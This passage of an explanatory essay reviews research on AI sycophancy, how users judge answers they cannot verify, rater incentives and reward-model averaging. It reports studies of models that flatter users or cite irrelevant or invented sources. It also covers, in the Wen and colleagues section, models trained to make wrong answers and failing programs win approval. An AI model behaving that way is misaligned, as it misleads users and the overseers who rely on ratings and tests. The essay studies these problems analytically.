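All three scores were only slightly lower with extra sycophancy, and the difference in wanting the same chatbot again could be chance (p < 0.10). But if people wanted more flattery, all three scores should have been higher. The newer model's advantage was about three to four times as large as these differences, so participants did respond to differences between chatbots.

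Participants may have marked the more sycophantic chatbot down because it helped them less, rather than because it flattered them. It mentioned fewer facts and, where a task had a correct answer, gave it less often. If they did so because it helped them less, that would slightly support the second premise. They also asked for AI advice more often on complex tasks and on those with a right answer, and less often on moral ones, which suggests that many of them came for information.

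The chatbot's information helped participants despite its slant. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants who had leaned in opposite directions made decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and errors on tasks with a correct answer fell by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers who had not yet seen the results, and 82% expected AI advice to drive people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the convergence but didn't push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

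Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it. If an assistant nearly always supports its users, they learn little from its support but a lot from an objection. In line with this, the ordinary chatbot brought decisions closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. But users can correct only for the amount of slant they are used to, which may be why the extra slant did more harm.

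In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, with replies at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply was polite and supportive within limits, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorified the user's point of view. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic.

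The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. For conflicts in personal relationships, people found the most extreme replies warmer than the merely sycophantic ones. The exchanges were invented, and someone upset about a real quarrel might tolerate or want more flattery.

### Too blunt and too flattering

These results can be consistent if people like a moderate amount of sycophancy more than very little or a lot. Suppose we score assistants from 0, for one that opposes everything the user says, to 10, for one that endorses everything. A typical user might like a score of 6 best and like an assistant less the further its score is from 6.

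This user would prefer an ordinary assistant at 6 to a hostile one at 1, which is roughly the choice in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. They would also prefer a sycophantic assistant at 8 to one at 3 that avoids all affirmation, as most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did. But they would prefer the ordinary assistant at 6 to the sycophantic one at 8, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's findings. A user can therefore dislike both a blunt assistant and extra flattery.

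The ratings that Naveed and Fain collected are also consistent with this. Their participants clearly preferred the baseline to the objective version, but neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the baseline. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference in either direction. If the true difference is small, a company would gain little by making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic.

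The best level probably varies by person and by purpose. Someone who wants help with a tax form may prefer a 4, and someone who has just argued with their sister may prefer an 8. That could explain why the studies of personal advice found the strongest preference for sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann, whose tasks were mostly economic, found no preference for more sycophancy than people already get.

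### Whether markets push towards more flattery

People often worry that competition will make assistants ever more flattering. Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophancy attracts users, so developers have little incentive to reduce it and market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But if users like assistants most at a certain level of sycophancy, companies have a reason to raise it only to that level.

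Conlon and Schwardmann examined whether sycophancy was rising across 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They sent every model the same 60 opening messages, two for each of the thirty decisions, one leaning each way. They then counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in the model's first reply. On average, every model gave more support than opposition. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less so than the version with extra sycophancy. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year.

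Conlon and Schwardmann take this, together with their ratings, as a sign that models may already be near users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. The evidence fits that interpretation but doesn't establish it. Companies could easily make models more sycophantic and haven't, but the reason might be concern for safety or their reputation. Similar training methods could also produce similar levels of sycophancy, even if no company was aiming for what users like. And an average over many models can hide a brief lapse by one company, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

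The test also covered only first replies to strangers, mostly about economic decisions, whereas real assistants increasingly have information about their users. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Personalisation could therefore make assistants more sycophantic even if no user ever votes for a more flattering answer. It could also let a company give each person the level of sycophancy they like best, which for some people and subjects may be well above today's average.

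So the evidence doesn't suggest that markets will keep increasing flattery, or that they will reduce it. If assistants are already near the level of flattery that users like best, a company that made its assistant franker would probably get lower ratings, as happened with the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini. Competition could then keep sycophancy roughly where it is, even if users would be better off with less.

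How much sycophancy users like also depends on what they notice. Yu and Rau's participants recognised lavish praise and trusted it less. But when Conlon and Schwardmann compared the parts of sycophancy, they found that flattery was the least related to how conversations affected people's decisions, and the share of supporting arguments was the most related. Users can easily spot gushing praise, but they need to know what an assistant left out to notice that its arguments are one-sided. A company that followed its ratings might therefore reduce the praise without making the arguments more balanced.

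## What readers go by when they cannot check an answer

Missing facts and false ones are as hard to notice as one-sided arguments. People usually ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't compare the reply with the truth. Many never find out whether it was right. Economists call something a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, and factual answers fit that description. Readers therefore judge an answer by whether it cites sources, goes into detail, sounds sure of itself and reads well.

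Trusting detailed answers with references is sensible when the author is human, because someone who writes three such pages has usually done some reading. A language model, however, can produce references, detail and a confident tone for a false claim almost as easily as for a true one. A reader who sincerely wants accuracy can therefore vote for the wrong answer because it looks more accurate.

### How many errors readers must notice

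A short calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a wrong answer is more pleasing than a correct one, perhaps because it is fuller or more confident. Let g be the extra approval it gets for being pleasing, c the approval it loses if a reader notices the error, and d the probability that a reader notices. On average, the wrong answer's lead is g − d × c, so it wins whenever

g > d × c

When g = 0.2 and c = 1, the wrong answer wins if fewer than one in five readers notice the error. Among 100 readers, its pleasing qualities earn it 20 points, and each reader who notices the error takes away one. It finishes 5 points ahead of the correct answer if 15 readers notice and 5 points behind if 25 do.

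The variable c measures how much readers care about accuracy. Readers who care three times as much about errors (c = 3) need to notice only one in fifteen to cancel the same advantage. But caring more has no effect on errors that nobody notices, because c is multiplied by d, the share of errors readers notice. A false citation can make matters worse by making the answer more pleasing and by reassuring readers who might otherwise have checked it.

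These values are invented, but Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, give some idea of how rarely people check. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some participants saw answers with one or five numbered citations, and could hover over a number to see the source's web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%.

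If those readers noticed every error and nobody else noticed any, d would be about 0.1. With c = 1, a wrong answer would then need an advantage of only a little over 0.1 to win. The true d could be higher, because people sometimes know enough to spot a mistake unaided, or lower, because a web address alone rarely exposes one.

### Citations that nobody opens

The same experiment tested whether citations have to be relevant to earn trust. For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the real sources with random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

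Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed Google's AI-generated search answers to 4,927 people, a representative sample of American adults, on subjects such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid or invented references had the same effect as valid ones.

The kind of false reference may explain the difference. A random web address about a different question can look wrong at a glance, while an invented reference on the right subject looks real. People are more likely to punish an error they can see without leaving the page.

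It is less clear whether references also discourage checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations trusted the answers less, which suggests that people check mainly when they are already suspicious. Li and Aral likewise found that people who trusted the AI answers more spent less time examining them. But their participants who saw answers with references clicked more and spent more time on the results than those who saw answers without them. References may reassure some readers and give others something to look into.

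*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recorded which answers people chose, which trust ratings don't show. Visitors to a public site asked questions, saw answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and picked the one they preferred. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had another AI model read the cited pages and label each citation as supporting the claim beside it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

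They then added the number of each kind of citation to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how each kind was related to an answer's chance of winning. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

A coefficient of 0.29 means that an answer's score rises by 0.29 for each unit of relative difference in citations, not for each extra citation. Miroyan and colleagues followed a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of votes on the Chatbot Arena site. For each feature, the method divides the difference between the two answers by their sum, then rescales the result so that features can be compared. Six citations against two gives 4/8, or 0.5 before rescaling, and so does sixty against twenty.

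If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit lead in supporting citations should win 1 / (1 + exp(−0.29)) = 57% of the time. A one-unit lead in irrelevant citations also gives 57%. So voters rewarded citations that had nothing to do with the claim about as much as citations that supported it.

This doesn't show that voters preferred false claims, because many of the claims with irrelevant citations may have been true. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected these citations, they found some to pages on neighbouring topics and some for claims that went slightly beyond their source, as well as some with invented connections. With only about 800 conversations, they could also have missed a modest penalty for contradictions.

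It also doesn't show that the citations caused the votes. Models that search more widely tend to cite more sources, and their answers may be better in other ways. Still, the votes weren't random. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Length

Longer answers won more often on Search Arena too, where a one-unit lead in length gave an answer a 58% chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.33). On questions that asked for a single fact, the chance fell to 54% (0.16), so voters evidently valued length less when a short answer would do. LMSYS found a similar preference for length in general conversations, with a coefficient of 0.25, compared with 0.03 or less each for headings, lists and bold type.

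We can't tell from votes whether length misleads people, because a longer answer may be better. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly in experiments with 301 people. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer to a question, often one too hard for them to answer unaided, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They tended to overestimate it when they read the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations raised their estimates further, even when the answers were no more accurate. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5, but how people read has probably changed less than the models have.

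### Readers who know the subject

If people reward irrelevant citations because they can't tell them from good ones, readers who know the subject should reward them less often. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. In each comparison, both models received the same passages from published papers and had to write plain text without headings or bullet points. The team reports 20,832 votes, and had an AI model label the citations in 3,000 of the comparisons.

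The table compares the coefficients on the two sites, with the chance of winning for a one-unit lead in brackets.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Number of citations | 0.21 (55%) | 0.04 (51%) |
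| Length | 0.33 (58%) | 0.14 (54%) |

The sizes aren't strictly comparable, since a unit may represent a different gap on each site, so the change of sign is more informative. Bad citations helped an answer on Search Arena and hurt it on SciArena, where voters also cared much less about the number of citations. But Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so contradictions could account for much of the penalty on SciArena.

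Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes with a statistical model that allowed for more differences between models, subjects and types of question. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that cited more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Length no longer had a significant effect. The researchers who voted seem to have valued the variety of sources more than the number of citations.

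Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with PhD-level annotators. In some answers, the text cited a number that wasn't in the reference list, or the list included an entry that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Readers can spot a missing reference without opening any papers, and it can be a sign that the model invented the source, though the claim itself may still be true.

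Expertise and ease of checking both seem to change what people reward. They raise d in the threshold. The SciArena voters knew the field and could look at the cited papers, while Search Arena was open to anyone, with questions on any topic. But people were not randomly assigned to the two sites, which also differed in training, formatting and the sources available to the models, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

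Expertise also has limits. The ResearchQA annotators preferred longer answers by 21.4 points per standard deviation, about twice the penalty for mismatched references. When three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community, they didn't know the subject well enough to assess 17 of them, and they judged 12 of the other 133 to be wrong. Even specialists are laypeople on most questions, and most people who use an assistant aren't specialists in what they ask about.

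Developers often use AI models instead of people to judge answers for training data, so an error that experts penalise may go unpenalised there. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges didn't penalise mismatched references as the annotators did. They marked answers down when the researchers scrambled the titles or changed the dates in the reference list, but they had no access to the sources, so they couldn't check what a cited paper contained.

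### Answers that admit doubt

An assistant could make errors easier to notice by telling users when it is unsure. User approval would encourage this only if people react well to the admission.

The most direct way for an AI model to admit doubt is to decline to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics. Some replies were true, and others were false versions that the researchers had written in a similar format. In four of the five groups, participants also saw two or four refusals, some with a brief reason. All participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

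Participants liked true answers best, then false ones, then refusals. Answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, while true answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. Training a model on these ratings would teach it to guess, as many standard tests of models also do.

Participants mostly didn't know which answers were false, so their preference for false answers over none doesn't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods to silence. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but only by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Given the overall average of 3.5, false answers must have scored about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants had some doubts about these answers, but an answer that is probably right is worth more than none. If the researchers had revealed which answers were false, the order of preference might well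 have changed.

Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare. When the system refused twice in 18 replies, explaining that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the increase was not statistically significant. At the end, however, participants rated the systems that refused no worse overall than the one that always answered, though people who particularly dislike uncertainty were an exception. A company that collects only ratings of single answers will therefore see caution lower its ratings more than it would if it asked people about the assistant as a whole.

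Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people think a system is more reliable when it does answer if it sometimes refuses. Participants rated its answers no more accurate than those of the system that never refused.

An assistant can also answer and mark the parts it is unsure of. In another part of their experiment, Li and Aral highlighted passages in colours that showed how confident the AI was. The highlighting made people trust the answers less and made them less willing to share them. The drop was larger when only low-confidence passages were highlighted, but trust also fell when high-confidence ones were highlighted too. Simply raising the question of confidence seems to have made people warier. Lower trust might have been appropriate, but a company that measures approval would see it as a sign of a worse product.

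People judge answers better when the wording matches the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues wrote explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording fitted the model's own estimate of being right, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy on tasks. Hedging therefore need not always reduce approval, at least where people can tell that the hedges are useful.

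Whether hedges help readers depends largely on where they appear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI partner over a series of turns. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the partner was wrong, people accepted 34% of its errors instead of 59%. Their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed, at 74% compared with 79%. The hedges covered only 36 turns, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

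No real assistant can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. When the hedges followed the AI's uncertainty instead, they missed some errors, and people accepted those errors slightly more often than they had without any hedging (62% compared with 56%). They may have taken a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. Misplaced hedges also made people think the AI was less likely to be correct.

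Even perfectly placed hedges could count against an assistant in training. The fall in acceptance from 59% to 34% was good for users, because they accepted fewer errors. But if a company judged answers by whether users accepted them, the assistant would score worse for hedging, and training would push it to drop the hedge and sound sure.

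## Paid raters, leaderboard voters and end users

Many of the judgments that companies use to train assistants come from people who never needed the answer. The market argument's third premise, that companies record users' judgments faithfully, fails if the person judging an answer doesn't know why the user asked or loses nothing when the answer is false.

### Who judges an answer

Besides paid raters and end users, the judges include leaderboard voters, the volunteers whose votes rank models on sites such as Arena.

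| | Paid raters | Leaderboard voters | End users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose question they judge | Usually someone else's | Their own, perhaps invented to test the models | Their own |
| Instructions | A scoring guide | Pick the better answer | None |
| Time | Limited by pay and deadlines | Their own choice, sometimes about a minute | Their own choice |
| Knowledge | Anything from general to professional | Unknown | Know their own situation, but often not the subject |
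| What a false answer costs them | Nothing | Usually nothing | Sometimes a lot, but often later |

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, uses leaked documents to describe paid rating at OpenAI. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they believe each user wants, then rate and criticise a set of answers. According to one guide, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". So the company does pass users' wish for accuracy on to raters. But raters can judge warmth by reading the answer, whereas they may have to look something up to judge accuracy. They also have to guess what the user meant.

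A paid rater's distance from the user can be an advantage. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A contractor who reads about a stranger's quarrel has no personal wish to hear that the stranger was right, so the contractor's rating of a flattering answer may be closer to the user's informed preference than the user's own vote.

Leaderboard voters ask their own questions, but they may not care much about the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes such voters as often untrained and anonymous, and as spending as little as a minute on each vote.

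End users have the most reason to care about errors, but they may discover them too late. For example, a user might miss a visa deadline because an assistant gave the wrong date, and learn of the error weeks after thanking the assistant and closing the conversation.

### What raters earn money for

A company that hires raters has what economists call an agency problem, because it pays people to act on its behalf but can't fully see how well they do it. It can count the tasks a rater finishes and compare the rater's scores with a guide or with other raters' scores, but it can't easily learn whether an answer later proved true.

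Suppose a platform pays $3 for a task that it expects to take ten minutes. A rater who reads two answers and picks the more convincing one in that time earns $18 an hour. A rater who spends another ten minutes looking up a reference earns $9 an hour. If the reference is false and four other raters missed it, the careful rater also disagrees with the majority, and a platform that checks raters against one another may lower that rater's score.

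Raters' own accounts suggest that such pressures exist. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli reprints a 2025 Guardian investigation based on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One of them said she was pressed to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. The raters earned $16 to $21 an hour.

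The screenwriter Ruth Fowler took on 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), she describes a project where raters scored an assistant's replies from 1 to 5 and justified each score. Managers asked them to copy the justifications word for word from the scoring guide. Copying makes the records consistent, but it leaves raters without approved wording for any problem the guide doesn't mention.

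Platforms also don't always pay raters for the time they spend learning the guide. A rater in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, which comes to $11.25 an hour overall. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers complain about unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. A union helped write that report, and people with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters, so none of these accounts shows how common the problems are. Google also told the Guardian that its raters help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. Even if that's true, biased ratings could mislead the company about which version is better.

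Some raters save time by using AI to do the rating. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that 404 Media found OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for this. When nobody catches a rater doing this, the company records the model's rating as a person's.

Companies have responded partly by hiring raters with more expertise. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reports that Scale AI, a supplier of training data, gradually took on better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. In early December 2026, advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. A nurse is more likely than a layperson to notice a wrong dose but, like other raters, never learns what happened to the person who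 asked.

### Confident errors

Hiring attentive raters isn't enough to make ratings reflect accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of paid online workers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most written by AI models. A different group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

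The researchers tested the crowdworkers' attention by sometimes showing them an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. They seem to have let their general impression of each answer influence their judgment of its facts.

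In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked a sample of 300 texts for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers found too few errors overall, and they missed more when the writing was authoritative. They thought the cautious texts had more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

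Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Confidence may raise scores, or good answers may sound confident, and the researchers' own checks weren't independent. But the difference between what the crowdworkers marked and what the researchers found is harder to dismiss. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments would learn to penalize confident errors too lightly.

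### Training on hurried judgments

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on a stand-in for such judgments. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers used 250 questions per task to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. Unlike most raters, these people earned more when they were right. A correct judgment of an answer about a passage paid $3, and a wrong one paid $1.50.

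| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

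People approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were barely more correct. People used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the extra approvals. The trained model had become better at making wrong answers look right, for instance by inventing statistics that supported its argument.

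Ordinary training probably wouldn't have the same effect, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

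Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Arena votes, giving both models the full passages and switching to a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little. They didn't rerun the version with task-specific ratings or repeat the human study. They also didn't retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

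Wen and colleagues showed that people can approve more wrong answers after a model is trained, but not that standard training usually causes this. The rerun also gives some support to the third premise, because preference data from ordinary voters helped make a model more accurate once the reward model was given the evidence. A rater who can't look anything up is in much the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the passage.

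### The same answers, different judges

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) directly compared how experts and crowdworkers judged responses to someone's troubles. In 48% of conversations, at least one crowdworker thought that a response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding where the experts found it dismissive. No two experts ever disagreed in that way. A single dissenting crowdworker was enough for a conversation to count towards the 48%, but the experts evidently shared a standard that the crowdworkers didn't.

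*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 American crowdworkers classified texts using a written codebook. They agreed less with other human coders than language models did. They disagreed with one another most on ambiguous texts, which suggests that some disagreement comes from the material rather than carelessness.

Qualified people can judge answers consistently. On SciArena, the voting site for scientific questions, Zhao and colleagues asked a second expert from a closely related field to judge 400 comparisons. The two experts agreed 82% of the time. When experts judged the same answers again at least two weeks later, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time. Their votes clearly reflect more than passing impressions, although specialists can share a mistake.

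People who have the relevant facts also tend to favour correct answers. In an experiment in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators saw pairs of answers along with the background information. They called the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 pairs. In the other 57, they preferred the answer that an AI judge scored as more correct 41 times, or 72%. The sample was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%.

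### AI judges

AI judges are cheaper and faster than people. According to a WIRED report summarised in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system that could replace them.

An AI judge may well be better than a hurried crowdworker. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), three researchers with doctorates reviewed the 20 essays on which AI and crowdworkers disagreed most about how much empathy the writer showed. Without knowing the source of each score, they preferred the AI's for 18 of the essays. However, all three co-wrote the study, and results from the most extreme disagreements can't show who is better on typical essays.

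Judging facts is harder. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and an AI judge decided whether open-ended exam answers were correct. They agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.65), but the judge wasn't equivalent to an expert. On SciArena, the best AI judge picked the same answer as the human voter only 65.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

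AI judges can also be too generous. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check suggestions for improving a product's design and found a false-positive rate of 43% against human verdicts. Adding one sentence that told the model to be conservative raised its agreement with the human majority (kappa) from 0.40 to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59 on this task, closer to the 0.72 that human experts reached with one another.

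An AI judge can agree more closely with human raters without becoming more accurate. If developers tune it to match raters who trust confident answers, it will score those answers highly too. It judges facts better than those raters only if it has other information to check against, such as a reference answer or access to the sources.

### Automatic checks and written standards

Software can sometimes test an answer without judging how it reads. A Chinese account of the data industry, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), explains that chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable to be very useful. Programming was an exception because a computer can run code to check whether it works, so models could learn by trial and error.

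Tests catch only the errors they cover. Wen and colleagues trained a model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators also tended to write only two or three simple ones. The trained model produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their few tests.

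Most answers can't be checked the way code can, by running it. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work in their fields. On one project for Mercor, a data company, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

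With this method, an expert has time to look up the facts once, and a model can then apply the expert's criteria to many answers. A pharmacist might specify that any answer about a certain drug must give the correct maximum dose. But criteria that cover only the dose won't catch a made-up study in the same answer. The criteria also reflect what the expert thinks a user needs, so they are more a substitute for users' judgments than a record of them.

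### What averaging does

Even if every rater reported their view accurately, the company would still have to combine conflicting views. The PRISM responses showed that people mean different things by truthfulness. Suppose an assistant can answer a contested question in four ways: with sources for each claim, with the expert consensus, with a contrarian view, or with a summary that commits to little. Users rank the answers as follows.

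| Share of users | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Sourced | Bland | Expert | Contrarian |
| 35% | Expert | Bland | Sourced | Contrarian |
| 25% | Contrarian | Bland | Sourced | Expert |

The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an answer 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each fourth. Everyone ranks the bland answer second, so it wins with an average of 2.0 points despite being nobody's first choice. The sourced answer averages 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.8, the expert answer 1.45 and the contrarian answer 0.75.

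A reward model ranks answers by their Borda count without anyone choosing that rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens when a company fits the usual Bradley–Terry model to enough comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear, because an answer's Borda points correspond to the share of comparisons it wins. In the example, the bland answer beats the sourced one with 60% of users, the expert one with 65% and the contrarian one with 75%. It wins two-thirds of its comparisons on average, which equals its 2.0 points divided by the maximum of 3.

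The proof covers any difference between raters that is missing from the reward model's input, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. Knowledge is one such difference. Suppose 10 raters in 100 are pharmacists who know that a dose is dangerous, and the other 90 slightly prefer the answer that recommends it. That answer wins 90% of the votes, and the reward model can't give the pharmacists' votes more weight because its input doesn't identify them.

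Averaging removes some mistakes. If the differences between raters are random noise that affects every answer equally, the reward model generally ranks answers by their average value to people. Raters who misclick or have a bad day therefore do little harm in a large dataset. Averaging doesn't remove a habit of overrating confident answers, because the habit affects some answers more than others, and collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of the biased ratings.

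Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. If leaving the information out saves each of 80 students 1 unit of trouble but causes each of 20 others 20 units, the students would vote 80 to 20 to leave it out, even though the group would be 320 units worse off overall.

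This kind of averaging may still choose the best single answer. In the four-answer example, a majority prefers the bland answer to each of the others, so switching to any of them would disappoint more people than it pleased. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A company that gave extra weight to strong feelings might end up serving the contrarians.

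Whether the compromise is good depends on how much users value each answer, which the votes don't record. Suppose users value their first choice at 10, their third at 2 and their last at 0. If they value the bland answer at 9, it is the best choice, since the sourced answer averages only 5.2. If they value it at 3, the sourced answer is better. The rankings are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the answer with the highest average value from comparisons alone.

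One proposed partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range shows the company that people's judgments conflict. The method was tested on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick an assistant, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Penalising replies with a wide range reduced this to 13%, and the model remained about as good at recognising helpful replies. But the method detects only disagreement, so it can't flag an error that nearly every rater misses.

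Personalisation is another possible solution, because an assistant that knows which group a user belongs to doesn't have to compromise between groups. It could give sources to the first group and the expert consensus to the second. But it has to work out what each user wants, and AI models tend to treat more information about a user as relevant than people do. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that human annotators considered about 20% of the attributes a model had inferred about a user relevant to a given prompt, while AI judges considered 40% to 60% relevant.

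Paid raters can't easily supply the missing information either. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers about code from the viewpoint of an imagined user with particular needs. They found the work exhausting, and several said they sometimes skimmed long answers and used rules of thumb to choose between them.

Personalisation also works better for style and emphasis than for facts. Two users can reasonably want different amounts of detail about a vaccine, but its side effects don't depend on who is asking. If the assistant learns that a user likes contrarian answers and gives a false one, it satisfies that user's revealed preference better than a bland one would, but leaves them worse informed.

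## Feedback buttons and A/B tests

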